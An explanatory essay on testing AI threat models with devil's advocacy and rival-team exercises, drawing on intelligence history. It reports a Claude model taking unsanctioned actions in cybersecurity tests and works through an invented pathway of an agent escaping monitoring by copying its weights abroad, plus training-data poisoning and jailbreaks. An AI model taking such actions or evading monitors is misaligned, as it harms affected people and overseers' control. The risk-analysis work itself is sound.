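# Using Opposing Teams to Test AI Threat Models Before They Inform Policy

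## What an AI threat model is and what a challenge can change

An AI threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm involving artificial intelligence, the steps that would lead to it, and how likely each step is. AI companies use threat models to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release and what safeguards it needs, and governments draw on them when they make rules for the technology. Because nobody can test a catastrophe by experiment, some organisations test a threat model by having people challenge it. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or argument, while a blue team defends it. The practice comes from military planning and intelligence work and is much older than AI. It is harder to determine whether such a contest improves the threat model's estimates.

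AI researchers took the term "threat model" from computer security, where engineers use it for a list of the threats to a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that in AI risk work, the term sometimes also covers the threats that the system poses to society.

A risk pathway is a chain of steps in a threat model that leads from an AI capability to a harm. A threat model usually contains several. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of Claude assesses the dangers of its own products, includes a threat model for sabotage by AI systems working inside powerful organisations. The report divides this threat model into eight pathways, plus a heading for "other pathways". In one of the eight, an AI model poisons the training data of its successors.

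Pathways come in two broad kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. For example, a few people with little money and no training could get a chatbot past its safeguards, learn from it how to make a chemical weapon, and use the weapon in a crowd. Loss of control is harm from AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) could copy itself onto rented computers abroad, where its developer cannot shut it down. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it an opportunity.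 They also report that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome.

### Why the estimates are hard to check

Risk estimates in aviation can be checked against experience. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and airlines fly enough hours to reveal a badly wrong estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite that rule as an example of what quantifying risk makes possible. They also acknowledge that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to validate their own models properly.

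Most recorded AI incidents are small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. This gives a usable frequency for one test set-up, but almost no idea of how often such a lapse would end in disaster. Analysts fill that gap by asking experts for their judgement, but little research has explored the limits of this technique in the field.

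The AI systems being assessed also keep changing. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. An accurate estimate can therefore be out of date by the time a minister reads it.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because developers know what they trained a model on, what went wrong during training and how it performed on internal tests, and outsiders mostly don't. Even an outsider invited by the developer may be unable to show the evidence for its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

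A threat model's authors have a stake in its conclusions. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists would strike a different balance between safety and speed, because a catastrophe would hurt them too and they would gain far less from going fast. She adds that the companies' claims are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. Critics have interests as well, since an organisation that depends on warning about AI for its survival has its own reasons to find risks.

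### One pathway in numbers

The figures below for the agent that copies itself are invented and describe no real system. The harm is a copy of the model running outside the company for a month during the coming year.

1. The company runs an agent that can reach both the open internet and the file containing the model: 0.5.
2. Given that access, the agent tries to copy the file out, against its instructions: 0.4.
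3. Given an attempt, the company's monitoring fails to stop it: 0.2.
4. Given a copy on the outside, nobody manages to shut it down within a month: 0.5.

The probability of the whole chain is the product, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

The words "given that" mean that step three is the rate at which monitoring fails against an agent that already has access and is trying to get out, not the rate at which it fails in general. Suppose the company took its 0.2 from a drill in which staff imitated a clumsy agent and the monitor caught 80% of the attempts. If a red team repeats the drill with careful attempts and the monitor catches 40%, step three becomes 0.6, and the result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

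The red team then notices a route outside the chain, in which an employee steals the file and runs a copy, with no misbehaviour by the agent. Suppose this route has a 3% chance of ending in the same harm and is independent of the first. The chance that neither route succeeds is 0.94 × 0.97, or about 0.912, so the chance that at least one does is about 8.8%. (Adding 6 and 3 gives 9%, which double-counts the cases where both succeed.) If the two routes tend to succeed together, perhaps because both exploit the same weak monitoring, the total is between 6% and 8.8%.

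### Four targets

A challenger can go after a step's probability, a missing route, the evidence behind a step, or the definition of the harm.

When the steps are probabilities, the smallest one is the most useful to challenge because it lowers the risk estimate the most. A critique that raised step one or step four from 0.5 to 1 would only double the result, while one that raised step three from 0.2 to 1 would multiply it by five.

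Missing pathways are harder to find than errors in the listed ones, because nobody can check that a list is complete. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly claims completeness as part of its argument, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". That is good practice, because a challenger can refute the claim with one convincing pathway that the company left out. Vaguer documents are harder to challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Meta for describing threat scenarios without precisely identifying the individual steps that lead to them. Without those steps, a critic can hardly tell which pathways the company has considered and which it has overlooked.

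A red team may discredit the evidence for an estimate without producing a better estimate. Suppose it shows that the clumsy drill is worthless but has no time to run a better one. Step three could then be anything from 0.05 to 0.9, which puts the result between 0.5% and 9%. The report should give that range. Murray and colleagues produce a range from the start by asking experts for a most likely value and an interval at each step, then running many random draws through the chain.

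An argument's evidence can also fail while the argument itself stays unchanged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while those filters were off. With the disclosure, the company also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. For any step in an argument that relies on a filter to block something, someone needs to check that the filter is on.

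The definition of the harm can change the figure as much as anything else. In the original 2% chain, a critic who counts any escape, even one lasting an hour, drops step four and gets 4%. Another critic, who counts only an escaped copy that does a billion dollars of damage, puts step four at 0.05 and gets 0.2%. Their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, though they may agree on every fact. Scope also changes the figure. If ten companies each run an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one of them suffers the harm is about 18%.

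Published documents differ on this point. In its February edition, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals separately with the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry body's survey of developers' safety policies, acknowledges that the policies vary in their risks, threat models and thresholds, so "low" risk may not mean the same thing at two companies.

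All four attacks can also lower an estimate. The red team might find that the company's network blocks any outgoing transfer as large as the model file, which would cut the probability of step three from 0.2 to 0.05 and the original result from 2% to 0.5%. Or it might find a missing step, such as an identity check at the firms that rent out computers, that would stop half of the copies and halve the total. An organiser who rewards challengers only for finding new dangers is unlikely to hear about the blocked transfer, so the estimate will tend to rise even if the actual risk does not.

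### What would count as an improvement

The obvious meaning is that the new figure is closer to the true probability than the old one, but the outcome of a single rare event barely tests this. If the year passes and no copy escapes, the analyst who gave 2% and the one who gave 8.8% can both say that the outcome supports their estimate.

Researchers can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, only over many forecasts. Even then, small probabilities are hard to tell apart. In 100 comparable cases, a true rate of 2% produces about two harms and a true rate of 6% about six. An observer who took three or fewer harms as a sign of the lower rate, and four or more as a sign of the higher, would still be wrong about one time in seven. Nobody has 100 comparable AI catastrophes to count. Researchers can measure whether the same people or the same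 procedure is well calibrated on questions that resolve sooner, but applying that result to catastrophes requires a further argument.

Filling in the four steps makes reasoning clearer straight away, though the reasoning can still be wrong. Two people who could argue for years over whether a risk is "low" can see that they disagree only about step three. Murray and colleagues make this one of their main arguments for using numbers, along with the point that a claim that something increases "significantly" is much harder to disprove than a claim that it increases tenfold. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The two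 labels alone don't show whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

A challenge is probably most useful to a policymaker when it leads to a better decision. Suppose the company has promised to hold back any system with a risk above 5%. Raising the estimate from 2% to 6% stops the release. Raising it again to 8.8% doesn't change the decision, even if the work behind it was just as good. A challenge can also help by showing where a safeguard would reduce the risk most, which in this example is the monitoring. False alarms can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

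### Six ways to arrange the contest

In devil's advocacy, an organiser assigns someone to build the best case against the prevailing view, whatever that person believes. Rival teams can separately analyse the same evidence and defend competing conclusions, as two groups did for US intelligence in 1976 when assessing Soviet strategic forces. Two advocates can instead argue opposing sides before a judge, who may know less about the subject than either of them. In an adversarial collaboration, people who hold opposing views work together and agree in advance what evidence would settle the matter. A team can also play the attacker and attempt, under safe conditions, the steps that a criminal or an uncontrolled AI would have to complete. Finally, a developer can submit its written risk argument to outside reviewers, as Anthropic did with METR. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section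 in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Most of what AI companies call red-teaming tests an AI model, not an argument about risk. People or automated programs attack the model to find faults, such as a prompt that gets it to ignore its safety training. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they get, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Testing an argument about risk means checking whether its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an argument of this kind in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with one review from inside the company and one from METR.

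The two activities inform each other, because a fault in a model or a monitor is evidence about one step in a chain. In the invented case, the careful drill against the monitor tested a system and raised the estimate for step three from 0.2 to 0.6. But spotting the employee who could steal the file required no access to the model, so a company could attack its own models every day and still leave that 3% out of its estimate.

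## Assigning someone to disagree: devil's advocacy

Devil's advocacy takes less staff time than any other way of arranging a challenge, because it needs only one person and perhaps a few days. The name comes from a post in the Catholic Church that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century. Its holder had to document every possible argument against making a candidate a saint. Marchio (2023) recounts this history in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, then describes how American intelligence officials spent more than a year in the 1970s trying to set up a similar post and failed.

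Admirers of a candidate for sainthood were too convinced to look for faults. Similarly, people who write a threat model can spend a year on the same chain of steps and stop noticing what they assumed at the start.

### The procedure

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a manual of structured analytic techniques, meaning step-by-step methods that are supposed to help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of their own minds. Devil's advocacy is one of these techniques, which mattdot, in *Devil's Advocacy*, summarises along these lines:

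1. Write down the main judgement, the assumptions it depends on and the evidence for it.
2. Choose one or more assumptions, stated or unstated, that look most open to challenge.
3. Go back over the information, looking for doubtful sources, signs of deception and large gaps.
4. Pick out any evidence that could support a contrary explanation.
5. Build the strongest alternative case and present it to the group in full, not as a straw man.

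After the exercise, the group may be more certain of its view, keep the view but want more work on particular points, or find flaws serious enough to change the conclusion. The technique suits questions on which a group has long agreed and where a mistake would have serious consequences. mattdot also recommends it to a manager who wants to reaffirm the group's confidence. That use should worry anyone who commissions a challenge to a threat model, because an advocate who knows the manager wants reassurance has an incentive to provide it.

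The US Army's *RT Handbook v6*, a manual for red teams, describes a blunter version in which the advocate takes a stated belief and tries to prove its opposite, first from the same evidence and then from new evidence that contradicts the belief. This works well for a claim such as "the monitoring is adequate" but badly for a probability such as 0.2, which has no opposite. The CIA's version suits threat models better because it has the advocate challenge an assumption.

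Either version requires someone to have listed the assumptions first. The *RT Handbook v6* has a separate exercise for that, which takes an hour or two. The analysts write the current view where everyone can see it, list every premise that has to hold, ask why each one must be true, and then cut the list to the essential ones. An advocate who skips this exercise will probably attack whichever assumption happens to be written down.

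In step four of the invented chain, the company estimated a 0.5 chance that nobody shuts down an escaped copy of its model within a month. Once the analysts write out their assumptions, that 0.5 turns out to combine two cases. They give the copy a 0.3 chance of lasting the month if the company knows it has escaped, and a 0.9 chance if the company doesn't know. They assumed the company would know two times out of three, so the total is 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5.

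The devil's advocate challenges the estimate that the company would know about the escape "two times out of three". Step four only arises if the monitoring has failed to stop the copy, and it may not have detected the copy either. She checks the evidence and finds that the figure came from an exercise in which the security staff knew from the start that something had escaped. She argues instead that the company would know only one time in three. The probability of step four then becomes 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the probability of the whole chain rises from 2% to 2.8%.

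The company shouldn't simply put her 0.7 into the chain, because she was told to defend a high figure and this is the highest she could defend. The exercise is useful because it raises a question that somebody can answer: when the monitor failed to stop a copying attempt in past drills, how often did it at least leave an alert that a person read?

A devil's advocate has to argue against what the group already believes. Staff at an AI developer may be comfortable believing that the risk is low, while staff at an organisation that campaigns about human extinction may be just as comfortable believing that it is high. Someone at the campaigning organisation who argues that the danger is greater is only agreeing with colleagues.

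### What groups with an advocate do better

Management researchers have tested the technique mostly on business cases. Small groups read about a company in difficulty and recommend a strategy, and the researchers compare groups that use different methods. In the "expert" approach, a planner gives the group a plan and nobody is assigned to attack it. In the consensus approach, the members talk until they agree. Some groups use dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a full rival plan based on assumptions opposite to those of the original. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of such methods in the fifty years after Richard Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry.

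*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) is one of the best-known studies of devil's advocacy. In the laboratory, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more ready to accept the group's decision.

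Two of the same researchers then repeated the comparison with working managers. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning through more than one round of decisions. Both conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. The managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but were less inclined to accept the group's decision.

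As the managers got used to the methods, they also made better decisions in less time and reacted to them more favourably. A company that appoints a devil's advocate only once, before a big release, is therefore likely to get worse results than one that uses the method regularly.

Part of the benefit seems to come from making better use of the group's existing members. In Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than the average of their own members working alone, while consensus groups did not. Beating that average is a modest achievement, since the best member might still have done better than the group.

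It is much less clear whether devil's advocacy is better than dialectical inquiry. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the reverse with 25 groups on a complex, loosely defined planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

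*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that devil's advocacy beat the expert approach. The pooled results did not show that dialectical inquiry helped on ill-structured tasks, which have no agreed method and no obvious right answer, even though the method's supporters had designed it for such tasks. Building an AI threat model is an extremely ill-structured task. On this evidence, an organiser who can use only one method should probably choose devil's advocacy, which also doesn't require writing a second threat model.

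Fjermestad found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy but the case and field studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry, so it is still unclear which works better. The experiments mostly used students, the field studies used practising managers, and leadership was present only in the field. Dialectical inquiry may need a leader who wants it to work. Consultants who wrote up their own projects may also have judged the results favourably, since a case study has no second company that faced the same decision without the method.

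In these experiments, the "better" decision is generally the one that graders preferred, because the company is imaginary and its plans can't be tested. A grader may prefer a plan for being thorough even if it would not make more money.

Hidden-profile experiments avoid that problem because they are designed to have a best answer. Researchers split the relevant facts among the members of a team so that nobody can find the answer alone, and teams often fail because they spend their time on what everyone already knows. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions on this kind of task than teams that discussed it freely.

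This is probably the closest of the laboratory tasks to work on an AI threat model, where the relevant facts are spread among different people. A security engineer may know that the company deletes its monitoring logs after a week. Someone who trains the models may remember that one of them once copied files without instructions, and a lawyer may know that a cloud provider takes ten days to answer a request to shut down a customer. None of these facts alone would change the estimate for step four, but together they might if someone were assigned to keep asking why the group was so confident.

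The teams made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that this conflict could make it harder for a team to carry out its solution, and they recommend the method only for teams that already have strong habits of constructive criticism. They also caution that the benefit may shrink when the facts are harder to piece together. Because of these limits, an advocate may help least in the teams that most need one.

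### Pretending to disagree and meaning it

All of those experiments compared an appointed advocate with some other procedure. The advocate looks less impressive next to a person who actually disagrees.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained a devil's advocate. The researchers counted and rated the solutions people produced. They also varied whether the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position she had to argue, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

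Differences in the arguments can't easily explain such a gap. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of this research, describes an experiment on a compensation case in which the sincere and the assigned dissenter used identical arguments. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth and her colleagues, people who heard a devil's advocate spent their effort on finding new reasons for what they already believed, which suggests one explanation for the gap.

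The researchers explain that pretence changes the conversation. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a dissent researcher says nobody can really argue with a person who is playing a role. You can't persuade her, because she has no view to give up, and your answer can't offend or relieve her. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, adds that listeners discount arguments they know to be insincere, and that an advocate may make only a token effort.

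In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either all members initially preferred the same option or one preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers then looked at which further articles and opinions the groups asked for. Groups tend to ask for ones that support their preference, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was part of the reason, since people who find that everyone agrees with them see little need to look for opposing information.

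These findings are consistent with the business-case experiments, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than one who actually disagrees. Organisers should be concerned that an assigned critic can sometimes be worse than none, if a group faces a weak challenge and comes away convinced that it has survived a strong one.

Nemeth's design also rules out the easy fix of appointing a devil's advocate from inside the company who thinks the risk estimate is wrong. One version of her experiment was close to this, with an advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing, and it was still less effective than plain disagreement. Giving a sincere critic the title of devil's advocate may weaken her objections, because colleagues can treat them as part of her job.

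An organisation that wants a serious case against its AI threat model can usually do better than assign a role-player, because it can find someone who believes that case. Intelligence agencies turned to role-players partly because some of their judgements had been accepted unanimously for years, whereas experts openly disagree about loss of control. A developer whose staff all share roughly the same view of the risk may have to look outside the company.

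A sincere dissenter can still be wrong, but according to Spirituality & Health, dissent leads people to look for more information and consider more alternatives whether or not the dissenter is correct. This is useful when a group is listing risk pathways, since even a bad objection may remind someone of a pathway everyone had missed. Dissent is less reassuring when the group has to settle on a probability, because an eloquent dissenter who is wrong can move the estimate away from the truth.

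Companies can now give the job to a language model. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with recommendations from an AI system while a language model raised objections. A language model that argued against the AI system's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it, usually without making the work feel much harder. Models have improved greatly since then, so the quality of the objections is unlikely to be the obstacle. But everyone still knows that the model is objecting because somebody told it to. A developer that asks its own model to attack the case for that model's safety has a further problem, because it is relying on the system whose honesty is in question.

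### What happened when intelligence agencies tried it

On 4 October 1973, the board of US intelligence agencies judged a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely. On 6 October, the CIA's bulletin described a military adventure by Syria's president as "suicidal", and Syria and Egypt attacked Israel the same day. The agencies had enough facts, but William Colby, director of central intelligence since September, accepted national security adviser Henry Kissinger's view that they had misinterpreted them. As Marchio recounts, Colby wrote that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

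One of his staff acted as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and by November the staff had tried the role three times, including on a paper about Soviet détente policy. They then interviewed the managers whom a permanent role would affect, and most opposed creating one.

Officials raised some of the objections decades before laboratory studies found similar problems. Managers argued that an advocate drifts into increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. Many papers also had deadlines too short for the exercise, and several officials thought colleagues should be questioning each other's judgements at every stage anyway. One senior officer asked what analysts should do if they had no grounds to think the advocate's position correct, and whether they should just ask policymakers to worry about it.

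Richard Shryock, who led the studies of past failures, thought the advocate's job was to prompt the analysts to rethink, and that policymakers didn't need to see the dissent. He wanted someone who didn't share the specialists' preconceptions, wasn't bound by their consensus and didn't read all of the day's intelligence. The advocate would be useful more for a different perspective than for superior knowledge. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the main intelligence estimates, disliked the idea and titled his memo "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities were sometimes wrong, but that it was rash to assume they always were.

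In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal that a senior officer act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important to US interests, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it. The 1974 study had more or less predicted this, observing that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect.

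Interest revived from time to time. A 1977 study called one use of a devil's advocate in a major estimate very useful. In 1982 a panel of senior reviewers called the technique's record mixed, but thought it could make analysts examine the evidence more thoroughly and suggested an experiment on one or two subjects. These were the opinions of people who knew the work well, but none of them counted how often an advocate had been right.

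Israel went further after the 1973 war, when its military intelligence service set up a permanent review office to argue against the service's own assessments. By the 1980s the office was well enough known for the CIA's journal to reprint an Israeli officer's account of how it worked and what it needed to succeed. According to Marchio, Israel's experience had some influence on the units that American agencies created later.

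In October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza and took Israeli intelligence by surprise. Israeli press reports indicated that the review office had circulated warnings in the weeks before the attack, questioning whether Hamas was deterred. If those reports are right, the office did what its founders intended, but it made no difference. The case is still weak evidence against such offices, because nobody has a list of the surprises this one prevented over fifty years, or of the times it warned and nothing happened.

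Commanders might reasonably pass over such a warning. Suppose that 50 of a service's 1,000 judgements are wrong. If an office must argue against all 1,000, the chance that a judgement is wrong is still 5% after the office objects to it. Suppose instead that an analyst speaks up only when worried, and objects to 30 of the wrong judgements and 95 of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the judgement is wrong is 30 out of 125, or 24%. A standing advocate can help a commander tell which judgements are wrong only through the content of its objections, such as evidence that nobody had considered, or by having permission to report that a judgement looks sound.

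The CIA's later attempt was looser. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director, George Tenet, ordered that a "red cell" be set up to think unconventionally about the full range of issues. Its members could choose odd questions. In March 2003, for example, they wrote about what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. Their memoranda were meant to provoke thought and were not presented as authoritative, so policymakers could read an artificial dissent without having to act on it.

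Marchio calls the Red Cell a success. It has lasted, unlike Colby's idea, and he notes that a small unit outside the main analytic offices was close to what officials had been willing to tolerate in 1974. But the cell already existed when the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programmes. The presidential commission that investigated the error in 2005 asked for a formal system of contrarian analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome", which suggests that it thought the existing arrangements did not challenge the agencies' conclusions enough.

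### Few agencies have measured the results

After the Iraq failure, US agencies trained many analysts in structured techniques, including devil's advocacy. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) asked whether the training had improved the analysis. None of the agencies whose staff they interviewed in 2014 routinely measured this. Agencies did grade samples of their reports for quality, but the graders didn't look at whether a technique had helped or check whether the judgements had come true.

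The few earlier tests gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy markedly in one of two controlled experiments published in 2000 and barely at all in the other. A 2004 experiment studied analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists all the explanations and scores each piece of evidence against each one. The method reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily lead to a real re-examination of assumptions and sometimes raised confidence in the preferred view.

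The researchers also ran a small pilot study of finished intelligence reports. The minority of reports that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the others. This fits the laboratory finding that groups with an advocate consider more alternatives, but the techniques may not have caused the difference, since careful analysts may be both more willing to use them and better at thinking of outcomes. Many analysts told the researchers that the techniques took too long for urgent work.

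In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) later tested accuracy directly by giving a probability task to analysts who had just trained in analysis of competing hypotheses and to others from the same intake who had not. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts.

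That experiment did not involve a devil's advocate, so it can't settle whether one would have helped. It does show that a respected technique can look rigorous and please its users without improving accuracy. It also gives any organisation with a budget for challenging its threat models an inexpensive baseline, which is to ask five people for separate estimates and average them. A devil's advocate ought to be able to improve on that average.

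### From business cases to rare catastrophes

Applying results from students advising an imaginary company to experts estimating the chance of a disaster requires several assumptions. The students' careers don't depend on the answer, whereas a devil's advocate in an AI company may be arguing against a release that her own manager has promised to customers. Collins notes in *Improving deliberation* that researchers have done less work inside organisations than in laboratories. The 1989 experiment with managers narrows this gap a little, but it still took place in a laboratory.

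It is a bigger leap to conclude that devil's advocacy improves probability estimates as well as plans. After hearing objections, a group can recommend a better strategy but have no more precise idea of how likely that strategy is to fail. The business-case experiments measured recommendations and assumptions, so their results don't show whether a devil's advocate would bring an estimate of 2% closer to the truth.

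There is even some reason to fear the opposite. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers what might happen rather than to predict what will. That defense doesn't apply when someone puts a probability on each pathway. Suppose an advocate presents ten detailed ways for an AI agent to escape, and the experts give each one a 1% chance because anything less would feel dismissive. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. The experts might have said 2% if asked only how likely an escape was, and the exercise doesn't show which figure is better.

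One remedy is for the advocate to look for missing pathways and weak assumptions, the tasks for which the evidence for devil's advocacy is strongest, while other people set the probabilities after hearing her. They should write down their estimates before and after she speaks. If an estimate changes, they should be able to name the fact or argument that changed it, not just say that she was persuasive.

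The intelligence officials of the 1970s wanted to reserve devil's advocates for judgements that would be disastrous if wrong. That rule does little to narrow the choice in AI, because nearly every threat model worth writing involves such a judgement. A developer could instead assign the advocate to the step that does most to keep the model's overall estimate low, if everyone involved has long agreed on that step. If experts already disagree about a step, an organiser can bring them together to argue their real positions.

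A company could also test the method on its own forecasts. Developers regularly forecast how the next model will score on a test of dangerous capabilities, or what share of simulated attacks a new monitor will catch, and they learn the answers within months. They could assign a devil's advocate to a random half of these questions, ask several people for independent estimates on the other half, and compare the errors once a few hundred answers were in. In the invented chain, the company can check the estimate for step three this way because it can keep running drills against its monitor. Checking whether the advocate's 0.7 or the company's 0.5 was closer for step four would require releasing a copy of the model for a month, which nobody will do.

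## Two teams given the same evidence: the 1976 Team A/Team B exercise

In a Team A/Team B exercise, the challengers write a rival judgement, whereas a devil's advocate attacks one that somebody else has written. Decision-makers then hear from both teams. The method is named after an exercise on Soviet nuclear forces that US intelligence agencies ran in 1976.

The organiser gives both teams the same raw material, keeps them apart while they write, has them swap drafts, and then brings them together to defend their work. In the invented case of the AI agent that copies itself, each team would get the monitoring drill logs, transcripts of the agent's tests and the security staff's notes. One team might defend the company's 2% and the other 10%. Managers could then see which of the four steps the teams disagreed about, and perhaps which piece of evidence they had read differently.

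This process can take months, as it did in 1976, but it lets the organiser fill the second team with people who believe the conclusion they are arguing for. That should be an advantage, because sincere dissenters did better than role-players in laboratory experiments. The 1976 exercise shows how sincere dissenters used secret evidence when a great deal was at stake, and historians can now check some of their claims against Soviet records.

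### From a letter to three panels

US agencies had both overestimated and underestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles. In December 1957 they forecast as many as 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviets had four in 1961. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* traces part of the alarm of the 1970s to the low forecasts of the 1960s.

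Some of the most worried people were on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and other public figures who oversaw the agencies for the White House. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a list of declassified papers, the board's chairman handed President Ford a letter on 8 August 1975. The chairman wanted a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would go through the agencies' secret data and write their own assessment.

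William Colby, the director who never made up his mind about a devil's advocate, resisted this idea too. With the unanimous support of the agency chiefs, he proposed that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were already preparing, according to the main public inquiry into the exercise, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). He also ordered an internal review of the agencies' record, which weakened his position. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes the board's executive secretary, who thought the review so damning that it "left no room for argument".

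The board examined the estimate, found weaknesses and repeated its request in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. When an official sent him the draft ground rules on 26 May, he wrote "let her fly!! OK" on the note.

The agencies also had less internal review than before. In 1973 Colby had abolished the office that drafted the estimates, and Garthoff writes that nothing equivalent replaced its board of senior reviewers. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* places Team B in this longer history of changes in how the agencies produced estimates.

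Team B consisted of three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for. Team A consisted of the officials from across the agencies who were already writing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces, a much broader document than any of the panels had to produce.

### How the objectives panel worked

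Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives. Before accepting, he asked whether its members should act as judges or as advocates. By his account, officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He took two members from a list the CIA offered him and proposed the others himself, including the arms-control expert Paul Nitze and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

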